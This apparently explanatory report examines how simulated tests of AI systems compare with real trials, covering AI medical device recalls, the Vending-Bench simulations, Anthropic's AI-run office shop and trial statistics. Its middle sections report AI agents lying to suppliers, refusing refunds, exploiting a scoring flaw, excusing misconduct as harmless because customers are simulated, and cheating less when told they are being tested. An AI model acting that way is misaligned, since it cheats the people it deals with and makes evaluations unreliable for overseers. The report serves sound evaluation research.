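Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

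Lee and colleagues counted tests on stored patient data as clinical validation, so their comparison of devices with and without reported validation does not separate benchmarks from physical trials. Devices averaged 1.9 recalls if tested on stored data, 2.0 if tested in prospective trials and 3.4 if no validation was reported. These averages give no sign that trials prevent more recalls than tests on stored data do. The researchers relied on public summaries, so they may have classed some devices as untested because the makers had not reported their tests.

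Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices from the same FDA list, 43 of them recalled:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference between devices with and without a study shrinks after adjusting for other features. For a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware, Ren and colleagues' statistical model estimates a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. One reason is that devices with their own hardware were recalled far more often (12.1%) than software alone (2.1%). Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, so hardware may explain part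 of their result. Ren and colleagues' method also pulls weak associations towards zero, which may make the benefit of a clinical study look smaller than it is. The data include only 43 recalls, too few to determine whether a clinical study lowers the risk.

Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used a device were the most commonly reported kind, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices. But recalls capture only some of the ways a device can fail in a clinic. A regulator has no reason to recall a stethoscope that works correctly but goes unused, or an eye-screening system that rejects blurred photographs as its makers intended.

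Trials that measure patients' health would detect such failures, but they are rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. Only three of those trials had an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life as their main measure. The search used links in the FDA's summaries, which would miss most trials that started after a device was cleared, so the true number is probably higher.

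## An AI agent running a simulated shop and a real one

The results of the AI stethoscope trial depended heavily on what doctors did with the device. An AI agent running a shop depends on other people even more, because it does almost all its work through prices, orders and messages. A shop simulator therefore has to simulate those people too. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built a simulated vending machine business for language models to run. It then helped Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a small real shop.

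### How the simulator creates customers and suppliers

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first version of the simulation. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with 12 slots. It can search the web, send emails, check its money and stock, and keep notes. It instructs a second agent to do the simulated physical work, such as filling the machine, changing prices and collecting cash. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, depending on the tool. The clock does not move while the model is thinking, as in the robot tests with a paused clock.

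To buy stock, the agent looks up real wholesalers and emails them, but the messages never leave the simulator. Overnight, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes each wholesaler's reply using facts about the company from a search engine. When the agent's order includes specific quantities, a delivery address and an account number, the goods arrive a few days later.

The simulator uses a formula in place of customers. For each product, GPT-4o sets a normal price, the number of items sold per day at that price, and a price elasticity, which determines how strongly sales react to price changes. Once a day, the simulator multiplies normal sales by a price factor and by factors for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products on offer. It then adds random noise and caps sales at the number of items in the machine.

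Suppose a can costs the agent $1, normally sells for $2 and sells ten times a day at that price, with an elasticity of −1.5 (all invented figures). At $2.50 the price is 25% above normal, so sales fall by 37.5% to about six cans, and the daily profit falls from $10 to about $9.40. At 80 cents sales rise to 19 cans, and the agent loses $3.80 a day. The agent can therefore lose money by pricing badly, but the simulation has no individual customers who could request a product or bargain.

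### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The first score was the agent's net worth at the end of the run, with unsold stock counted at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. One person who knew nothing about the task beforehand did it for five hours through a chat window.

| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | $907 | $369 |
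| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was more than twice the human result, but only three of its five runs ended with more than the starting $500. Bad runs often began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of the delivery date, although they came later in the day. It sent its helper to fill the machine, got an error, and treated the error as an emergency. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Backlund and Petersson tested whether a full memory caused such breakdowns, but found almost no correlation (0.17) between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped.

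The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. The company added problems it had met while running real vending machines. Suppliers may overcharge or cheat, deliveries may come late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

| Model | Average balance after one simulated year, to the nearest $100 |
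|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

These selected results come from the company's leaderboard, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from mid-November that ranks Fable 5.2 twelfth. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, nearly four times the best model's balance.

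AI companies take the test seriously. According to *Reality*, Latent Space's interview with the founders of Andon Labs, their test was the only outside one with its own section in Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model.

### A month in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first real trial, in 2025. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff did the physical work for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, which the model was not supposed to know.

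The office was a test site rather than field use, because almost all the customers were Anthropic employees and many of them immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for harmful instructions, and it was good at finding suppliers of unusual products. But it lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the agent to run the business. The main failures were these:

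- *Sales below cost.* After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted one too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Buying a large number of cubes and selling them for less caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.
- *Discounts won by persuasion.* Customers talked the agent into discount codes, lower prices after it had already given a quote, and free items, including a cube. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff. The agent agreed, announced an end to discount codes, and was offering them again within days.
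- *Missed profits.* A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind.
- *Invented facts.* For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.
- *Confusion about its own identity.* On 31 March the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it sent many emails to the company's security staff, and it later explained the episode with a meeting that had never taken place.

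Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a slightly older model, had failed to make money in two of its five simulated runs, so one losing month in the real shop should not have been surprising. The simulation was much less useful for predicting how the shop would lose money.

### Which failures the simulated customers could have produced

| Failure in the office | Could it happen in the first simulation? |
|---|---|
| Sales below cost | Partly. The agent could set a bad price, but no customer could ask for a metal cube |
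| Discounts won by persuasion | No. Customers could not write |
| Missing a $100 offer | No. Customers could not make offers |
| Invented payment account | No. Customers paid at the machine |
| Confusion about identity | Partly. Agents broke down in similar ways, but not in conversations with customers |

In simulations before the office trial, Gemini 2.0 Flash had begun to narrate its own despair as a story, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had sent a supplier a legal ultimatum with a deadline of one second. These breakdowns were a useful warning, from which a tester could have predicted that a long-running agent would sometimes lose track of reality. But it took a trial with customers to show that an agent would do so in front of them and claim to be wearing a blazer.

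The simulation missed most of the other failures because it lacked their cause. It used a demand formula in place of customers who could flatter the shopkeeper or claim a discount. Adding customers played by a language model that writes messages would probably have revealed that the agent gave discounts too easily. But two features of the office would be hard to simulate.

Real customers can be more persistent than simulated ones. Suppose the agent resists any single argument for a discount 95% of the time (an invented figure). A simulated customer who gives up after one refusal will get a discount 5% of the time, while an employee who enjoys the game and tries ten different arguments will succeed about 40% of the time. Real customers also learn from each other. One request for a tungsten cube started a fashion, and many customers used earlier discounts to bring down their own prices. Simulated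 customers who each talk to the agent separately would not do this.

In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs added several difficulties with suppliers but only one with customers, demands for refunds. The newer models make the opposite mistake here. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 refuses customers refunds and that Grok 4.7 refuses most of them. Both also lie to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for instance, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged these lower prices. The instructions encourage such behavior by stating that only the agent's bank balance counts.

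The model in the office gave too much away, while models in the newer simulation give too little. Some of the difference surely comes from the year and a half between the models, but the simulated customers matter too. An agent loses little by cheating a customer who never returns and cannot warn anyone else. A developer who used only the simulated balance to improve an agent could make it worse at dealing with people.

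### Better results in the office, bankruptcy in a newsroom

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), its December report on the second phase, describes a much better business that rarely had a losing week. The company replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

Several changes plausibly helped. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to research cost and delivery time before quoting either, which raised prices and lengthened waiting times but made both more realistic. Anthropic considers this instruction one of the most effective changes. These measures directly address sales below cost, and a simulator that let customers request unusual goods could have tested them.

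Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence" until the company rewrote their instructions. Anthropic suspects that the business may have become profitable in spite of the chief executive, whose poor performance it attributes partly to both agents running on the same model and sharing its blind spots.

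Readers cannot tell from the report how much the newer models contributed, because the tools, instructions and staff also changed. Customers also grew tired of asking for discounts, and an agent that gets fewer requests will give fewer discounts even if it is as easy to persuade as before.

Some employees then tried other tricks. One proposed that the shop promise to deliver 400 pounds of onions in January at 65 cents a pound, and pay the difference if the price rose. At a dollar a pound, the shop would have owed $140. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that employee as a guard for less than California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, another employee convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole part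 of the company had backed one suggestion, and then proposed changing it to include a colleague's name. The shopkeeper confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive and announced that the colleague had won the job, so Anthropic had to step in.

A simulated customer could propose any of these things if someone thought of them first. A language model playing the customer might invent a few tricks unprompted, but probably not the ones that a building full of engineers would find for fun over several months.

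The company then handed the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. Futurism reports that one agent ran a kiosk in the newsroom and another acted as its chief executive, with a starting balance of $1,000. The agents bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business failed. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters had talked the agent into giving away all its stock.

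Reporters looking for a story are harder on a shop than most customers, so the bankruptcy overstates the losses to expect from an ordinary office. But it does show that the agent's better results with Anthropic's employees did not mean it was hard to manipulate. Anthropic had hoped to learn this kind of thing from the trial, because its own employees had largely stopped trying to manipulate the agent.

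### A store, a café and some websites in 2026

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) recalls that the machines did badly at first and became workable about six months later. The company came to see them as too easy and moved on to larger businesses.

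A series of Claude models has run a store on Union Street in San Francisco and hired people to work in it. Between 4 March and 22 June 2026, its bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612, partly because of rent. It made 512 sales worth $17,194, fewer than five a day. Fees for running the models came to $15,744, leaving $1,450 of that revenue for goods, wages and rent. A reporter from the news site SFGate who visited in September found no customers, and the store was still losing money.

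One of the store's models, Claude Opus 4.7, had averaged $10,937 in the simulated year. The two results are not a paired trial, since a rented store is a much harder business than a vending machine at $2 a day. They are also scored differently, because the simulated balance leaves out the cost of running the model. That omission hardly matters for GPT-6 Astra, whose $810 cost for a simulated year is about 5% of its balance, but in the real store the model fees were 92% of revenue.

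Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a café in Stockholm and lost about $6,000 before fixed costs, spending $15,000 with suppliers and taking in $9,000. It ordered too much, and it was still easy to fool. When a customer wrote to claim a 99% discount, it explained how to ask the barista for it. Results improved modestly after Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5, but Petersson warns against reading too much into this, because Gemini ran the café during the publicity of its opening and GPT-5.5 took over in calmer conditions. GPT-5.5 was also harder to persuade. It refused a free item to an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers, which Petersson thinks may have been a missed opportunity.

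GPT-5.5 also made a subtler mistake when asked to justify the café's opening hours. It analysed past sales, found none outside those hours and concluded that the hours were ideal, although the café had never opened at any other time. The vending machine simulator could not produce this error, because it calculates sales once a day and has no opening hours. A café simulator could include opening hours, but its designers would have to guess how many people want coffee at 7 a.m. Opening early for a week would give a better estimate.

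Andon Labs has since started a test in which agents invent businesses and sell to the public. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the results as they come in. By early December 2026, eight of the agents' websites, including one for Christmas customers and one for funeral programs, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. These businesses are new, and many businesses run by people also lose money at first.

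### Simulated and human users of other software agents

Tests of other software agents have a similar problem. Developers often test customer service agents, for example, with a second language model playing the customer. That model usually follows a short script, such as returning the shoes but keeping the hat. It tends to make a definite request and explain it clearly, and it usually has no reason to deceive the agent.

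An AI agent can do well on benchmarks and still fall short at real work, even when nobody tries to trick it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The comparison here is between benchmark tasks and real tasks, not between simulated and real people, but both differences could affect how useful an agent is.

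The shop trials come closer to comparing simulated customers with human ones, but none of them is paired. To measure the effect of the customers alone, a tester would have to run the agent twice with the same model, instructions, tools and goods, once serving customers played by a language model and once serving human customers with the same aims.

Such a trial would be far cheaper than the track tests with a pedestrian dummy, because it needs only people with a chat window. Messages from Anthropic's employees would be a good source of goals for the simulated customers. Replaying them word for word would not be enough, because a recorded customer cannot change tactics when the agent refuses.

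### When the model recognises the test

The agent may also realise that its customers are simulated. A car's braking software responds to a simulated pedestrian according to its sensor data, and robots that slid along simulated walls did so because training had rewarded it. A language model, by contrast, may recognise from the situation, or remember from its training data, that it is being tested, and may act differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

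Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and, according to 新智元, recalled the paper about it, including that every product has an elasticity, a normal price and normal sales. It suspected that failing suppliers were traps and that complaints were test questions. Some of these suspicions were correct, since the published description of the test mentions both. The model placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes its low score to several causes, including this caution, weak bargaining and poor memory.

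Recognising the test probably lowered Fable 5.2's score, but a model can also use that recognition to excuse bad behavior. Petersson reports that an earlier model, Fable 5, considered withholding a customer's refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly justified its misconduct. An evaluator cannot tell from such a run whether the model would cheat a real person. The model may have really believed that nobody could be harmed, in which case the run is weak evidence about its honesty in a real shop, or it may have used the simulation as a convenient excuse and might find a different one there.

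*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on whether telling a model it is being tested changes how often it cheats. The experiment used a honeypot, a task that makes cheating easy in order to see whether the model will do it. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

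A tester who ran only the version with the extra line would have seen about a fifth of the cheating. The result comes from one very artificial task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. The 34% may underestimate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat if it had no suspicion at all, because a model this alert could recognise some honeypots without being told. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in the scoring of an ordinary programming task.

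Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal states as well as in its writing. For the safety report on Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading those states reviewed transcripts of simulated situations, and a judge then scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The share had been 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), who gives these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the report hardly estimates how the awareness changes behavior, or even in which direction.

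When a model recognises a safety test, the effect on the results could be modest or large. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 1% of transcripts, and recognising the test prevented all misconduct in 43% of them. If the transcripts are otherwise alike, the rate in the other 57% is 1/0.57, or about 1.75%, so the audit has understated the true rate by less than half. But the transcripts probably differ, because a model is most likely to recognise the scenes with the most obvious temptations, where misconduct would otherwise be most common. The true rate could then be several times higher. If some models behave worse when they think the people involved are not real, as Fable 5 considered doing, the audit could instead overstate it.

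More realistic simulations should help, but a physical trial does not remove the problem entirely. In the first office trial, the agent's instructions told it that it was communicating by email, but it discovered that it was using Slack. Anthropic mentions this kind of deception when it discusses the identity episode, but does not know what triggered the confusion. A published test also becomes easier to recognise, because later models may have read about it.

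Andon Labs is trying to combine real and simulated conditions by copying a business at a chosen moment. The copied agent keeps its real history of messages, orders and mistakes, and everything after that moment is simulated. Petersson reports that these agents show far fewer signs of suspecting they are in a simulation, especially in the first few exchanges.

Andon Labs used the method to study an incident on one of its AI-run radio stations. A listener had asked Gemini for "Erika", a marching song of the German army in the Nazi period, and the agent had played it and later apologised. To estimate how often this would happen, the company repeated the request 25 times for each of four models in copies of the station. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did, although 25 trials can't rule out a rate of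 up to about one in nine. In some trials Gemini's reasoning included the song's history and the need for care, but the agent played it anyway.

Copying a business into a simulation works only after the business has run for a while, and from the moment of the copy its customers are simulated again. It is also hard to confirm that the agent believes the copy is real. During the talk, Petersson asked a fresh copy of the Union Street store whether it was in a simulation, and it replied that it ran a real store. A model that suspected a test might give the same answer, so reading its internal states, as Anthropic does in its audits, would be a stronger check.

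## How much a physical trial can prove, and how far its result carries

The stethoscope trial covered 205 practices for a year, but physical trials of robots and cars usually consist of a few dozen attempts at one site. A single attempt can reveal a failure, as the near miss at GoMentum did. Showing that failures are rare takes far more attempts, and they must cover more sites if the result is to apply elsewhere.

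### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose a system makes *n* attempts and never fails. Assume that each attempt fails with the same probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

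*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* attempts can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure in *n* attempts more than 95% of the time.

Twenty clean runs therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 15% (the exact formula gives 14%). A car with that record could still fail one crossing in seven. The five runs of the "safe" cases at GoMentum all passed, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. A hundred clean runs, as imagined earlier for the Austin parking lot, would rule out only failure rates above 3%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

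Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to fatal crashes in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In the United States, 1.09 people were dying in crashes per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than ordinary traffic. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

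If one death occurs during the trial, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes enough driving to observe roughly 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles.

Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo was driving two million miles a week in autumn 2025, and at that pace it would cover 275 million miles in a little over two and a half years. But the calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same, and each software release can change it. The release with the school bus fault was on the road for roughly three months before Waymo finished replacing it, so it drove at most about 25 million miles.

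Measuring the rate of more frequent events takes less driving. By the same calculation, a fleet needs 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, to show that it matches the human rates that RAND used. A company can reach those distances with one software version. But a good record on common events does not guarantee a good record on rare ones. Waymo's school bus fault, for instance, would not have shown up in a count of collisions.

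### Uncertainty around a success rate

When a trial records some failures, as most do, the tester needs a range around the measured rate. On Hickok's real robot arm, the best system succeeded in 29 of 45 attempts, or 64%. The Wilson interval, a standard method, gives a 95% range of about 50% to 77%. A buyer who needs a robot that works at least 60% of the time could not tell from this trial whether the system qualifies. The range narrows with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving its width takes four times as many, or about 180.

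Comparing two systems is harder still. The runner-up on that arm succeeded in 24 of 45 attempts, or 53%. If the true rates were 64% and 53%, testing each system on its own random layouts would take about 300 attempts per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both on the same layouts cuts this to about 200 per system, because a difficult layout tends to hurt both and so affects the difference less. At the best system's median time of 197 seconds, 200 attempts take about 11 hours, plus the time to reset the table between attempts.

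### Adding simulated attempts to physical ones

A simulator can run thousands of attempts overnight, but their average may be wrong. A team can estimate the error from a small number of paired trials and subtract it. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply this idea, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, to robot arms. Write *Y* for a physical result and *f* for the simulated result on the same case, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The estimate of the real success rate is

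(average of *f* over *N* simulated attempts) + (average of *Y* − *f* over *n* pairs)

Suppose a team simulates 1,000 random layouts and the robot succeeds on 780. The team then runs another 50 random layouts both ways, and the robot succeeds on 41 in simulation and 32 physically. The physical success rate on these 50 is 18 points lower than the simulated rate, so the estimated physical success rate overall is 78% − 18 points = 60%. The physical attempts alone would have given 64%. The combined estimate is lower because the 50 paired layouts happened to be slightly easier than the other 1,000, with a simulated success rate of 82% rather than 78%.

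The average difference is a fair correction for the whole set only if the team chooses the paired cases at random, which did not happen at GoMentum.

The method helps only if it makes the estimate more precise. Variance measures how widely a set of numbers is spread: it is the average squared distance from their mean. The variance of the combined estimate is

(variance of *Y* − *f*)/*n* + (variance of *f*)/*N*

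With physical attempts alone, the variance of the estimate is (variance of *Y*)/*n*. Simulated attempts are easy to run in large numbers, so *N* can be large enough to make the simulation's contribution to the variance, (variance of *f*)/*N*, negligible. Adding simulation then improves the estimate if the differences *Y* − *f* vary less than *Y* does. If *f* and *Y* have the same variance, this happens when their correlation is above 0.5.

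For a robot that succeeds 60% of the time, the variance of *Y* is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the simulator's only errors are missed failures in 10% of pairs, *Y* − *f* is −1 in those pairs and 0 in the rest, so the variance of *Y* − *f* is 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09. The table shows the effect of other patterns of error, assuming unlimited simulated attempts.

| Simulator's errors, as a share of all pairs | Variance of *Y* − *f* | Physical attempts needed to match the precision of 100 pairs |
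|---|---|---|
| 10%, all missed failures | 0.09 | 267 |
| 30%, all missed failures | 0.21 | 114 |
| 30%, half missed failures and half false alarms | 0.30 | 80 |
| 40%, all missed failures | 0.24 | 100 |
| 44%, all false alarms | 0.246 | 97 |

A simulator that always errs in the same direction harms the estimate less than one that errs in both, because the correction removes a steady bias but not random disagreement. With 40% missed failures, the simulator passes every case, so its results provide no information and neither improve nor worsen the estimate. With errors in 44% of pairs, the simulated attempts make the estimate slightly worse, and any mixture of the two kinds of error would be worse still.

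Hickok's digital twin ranked five systems in the right order, but adding simulated attempts in this way would have widened the typical system's range. Averaged over the five, the variance of the paired differences between simulated and physical results was about 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the physical results alone. A simulator can therefore be good enough to choose between systems without helping to measure how often one of them works. Hickok ran each simulated layout only once, and averaging many runs of each would probably have reduced the random part of the disagreement.

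Badithela and colleagues tested policies on about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and compared each physical result with the mean of at least 20 simulated attempts from slightly different starting positions. Each experiment used 60 of these pairs and 700 to 2,100 additional simulated cases. The scores gave partial credit, such as for grasping an object and then dropping it.

| Policy and test | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Physical trials saved |
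|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only on a tomato, tested on other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The savings in physical trials are smaller than expected, since cutting the variance from 0.104 to 0.054 should save nearly half of them. This is partly because the researchers used ranges with a stricter guarantee. These ranges are valid for any number of trials, whereas the simple formula is reliable only for large numbers.

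In the last row, π0 averaged 98% in the real trials, and its few shortfalls were unrelated to those in simulation. Simulation could not narrow the range because the real results hardly varied and the simulator added its own noise. This matters for safety testing because a system close to release should rarely fail.

The method assumes that the extra simulated cases come from the same population as the real ones. That is doubtful in these experiments, because the researchers took the extra objects from a different library, as no collection of thousands of real objects with matching 3D models exists. With four starting positions, π0 scored 82% on the simulated copies of the real objects and 77% on the library's objects. If the gap arose because the library's objects are harder, the estimate for the kitchen items is about five points too low, and the correction cannot detect this.

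The number of physical pairs also limits the gain. For π0 with four starting positions, the range stopped narrowing after about 5,000 simulated attempts, although the researchers continued to 50,000. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) criticizes existing methods in general for not turning abundant simulation into a proportional gain in knowledge about the real world. The approach is spreading anyway, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same estimator for fine manipulation tasks.

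Another version of the method gives the simulated results less weight when they predict poorly, so that a bad simulator does little harm. But it has to estimate that weight from the few pairs available. Badithela and colleagues tested such a method with one simulator standing in for the real world, and its ranges contained the true value less often as they added simulated attempts.

The rule of three also applies when physical trials are used to check a simulator's predictions about rare failures. Suppose a car passes a million simulated cases, and 20 of them, chosen at random, also pass on the track. The share of simulated passes that would fail physically could still be as high as 14%, however many cases were simulated. Lowering that limit requires testing more of the simulated cases on the track, or an argument from outside the data that the simulator represents every relevant cause of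 failure.

### More attempts or more places

So far the calculations have treated every attempt as independent. In practice, testers often repeat attempts in the same few scenes, and some scenes are harder than others. In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the variance of an average success rate measured in *K* random scenes with *J* attempts in each:

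(*σ*² + *B*/*J*)/*K*

Here *σ*² is the variance of the robot's true success rate from scene to scene, and *B* is the average variance of a single attempt within a scene. Adding scenes reduces the whole expression, but adding repeats within each scene reduces only the *B*/*J* term.

Take a robot that succeeds 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20 points between scenes, so that *σ*² is 0.04 and *B* is 0.20. Sixty attempts give these results:

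- ten attempts in each of six scenes: a standard error of 10 points
- one attempt in each of 60 scenes: a standard error of 6 points

Even unlimited attempts in the six scenes would leave a standard error of 8 points, so 60 attempts in different scenes give a more precise estimate.

The formula also shows how precise Figure's household success rate of 56%, from 420 attempts in 30 homes, is. If 20 points were also the standard deviation between homes, the 95% range would extend about 8 points either side of 56%, compared with 5 points if the 420 attempts were unrelated. However often a robot repeats its chores in a single home (*K* = 1), its rate in the next home could easily be 40 points higher or lower, and the trial can't show how much rates vary between homes.

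Gläßer and colleagues tried their method on IKEA shelves. A program generates a random arrangement of doors, drawers and empty spaces and gives it a number, which another laboratory can use to build the same shelf. They tested Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in one laboratory and Stretch, a wheeled robot, in a laboratory in another country. Over 568 attempts, Spot did clearly better, opening 71% of doors and 88% of drawers, compared with 18% and 64% for Stretch.

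Small samples could reverse the robots' ranking. Spot opened 65% of the drawers in one small group of arrangements, while Stretch opened 71% in a different group. With six to eight arrangements per robot, the smallest difference that the trial could reliably detect was 33 percentage points for doors and 23 for drawers. Using the same arrangements for half of the comparison would reduce these to 26 and 18. Each robot stayed in its own laboratory, so the study cannot separate the effect of the laboratory from that of the robot. One researcher built the shared shelves in both places, so the study does not include the errors that a second team might make.

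### Whether success rates carry to another site

A result that does not repeat at one site is unlikely to carry to another. *RoboDojo* (2026) ran three policies through all 18 of its real tasks three times. The overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points, but the variation for a single task reached about 15 points. Averages over many tasks are therefore much more repeatable than results on single tasks.

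Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, tested whether a rate survives a move. Their kit costs about $1,050 and consists of an SO-101 arm, two cameras, a set of objects and a photographer's light box that keeps the illumination constant. An overlay on the camera picture shows where each object should go. A person who had never used the kit built a second copy at another location, and the team ran four policies there. On the tasks that the policies had trained for, the averages were:

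| | ACT | SmolVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site (150 attempts each) | 21% | 29% | 32% | 53% |
| Second site (50 attempts each) | 22% | 28% | 32% | 54% |

On variations with new colours or instructions, the two sites differed by at most three points, and the order of the four policies was again the same. This is encouraging, but the match is closer than expected, because π0.5's average at the original site varied between rounds of 50 attempts with a standard deviation of 5 points. It was partly luck that the four policies landed within a point of their earlier averages, and the team ran only one round at the second site.

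Small departures from the kit sharply lowered success rates. With the light box switched off, the policy ACT folded a towel in 7% of attempts instead of 60%. Moving the wrist camera 2 centimetres to the left cut π0.5's success rate from 100% to 40% at folding and from 47% to zero at putting blocks in a box. The success rate carried over to the second site because that site was nearly a physical copy of the first. It may not carry over to a kitchen with a window, which would differ from both sites by much more than a 2-centimetre camera shift.

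Such sensitivity can also distort comparisons within one laboratory. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) describes robot arms working in parallel, with each task on a single arm. On one arm, the front camera was misaligned for every policy except MolmoAct2. If that camera mattered as much as Huang and colleagues' wrist camera, part of MolmoAct2's result on that arm reflects the camera's alignment and not the policy.

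### Whether rankings carry

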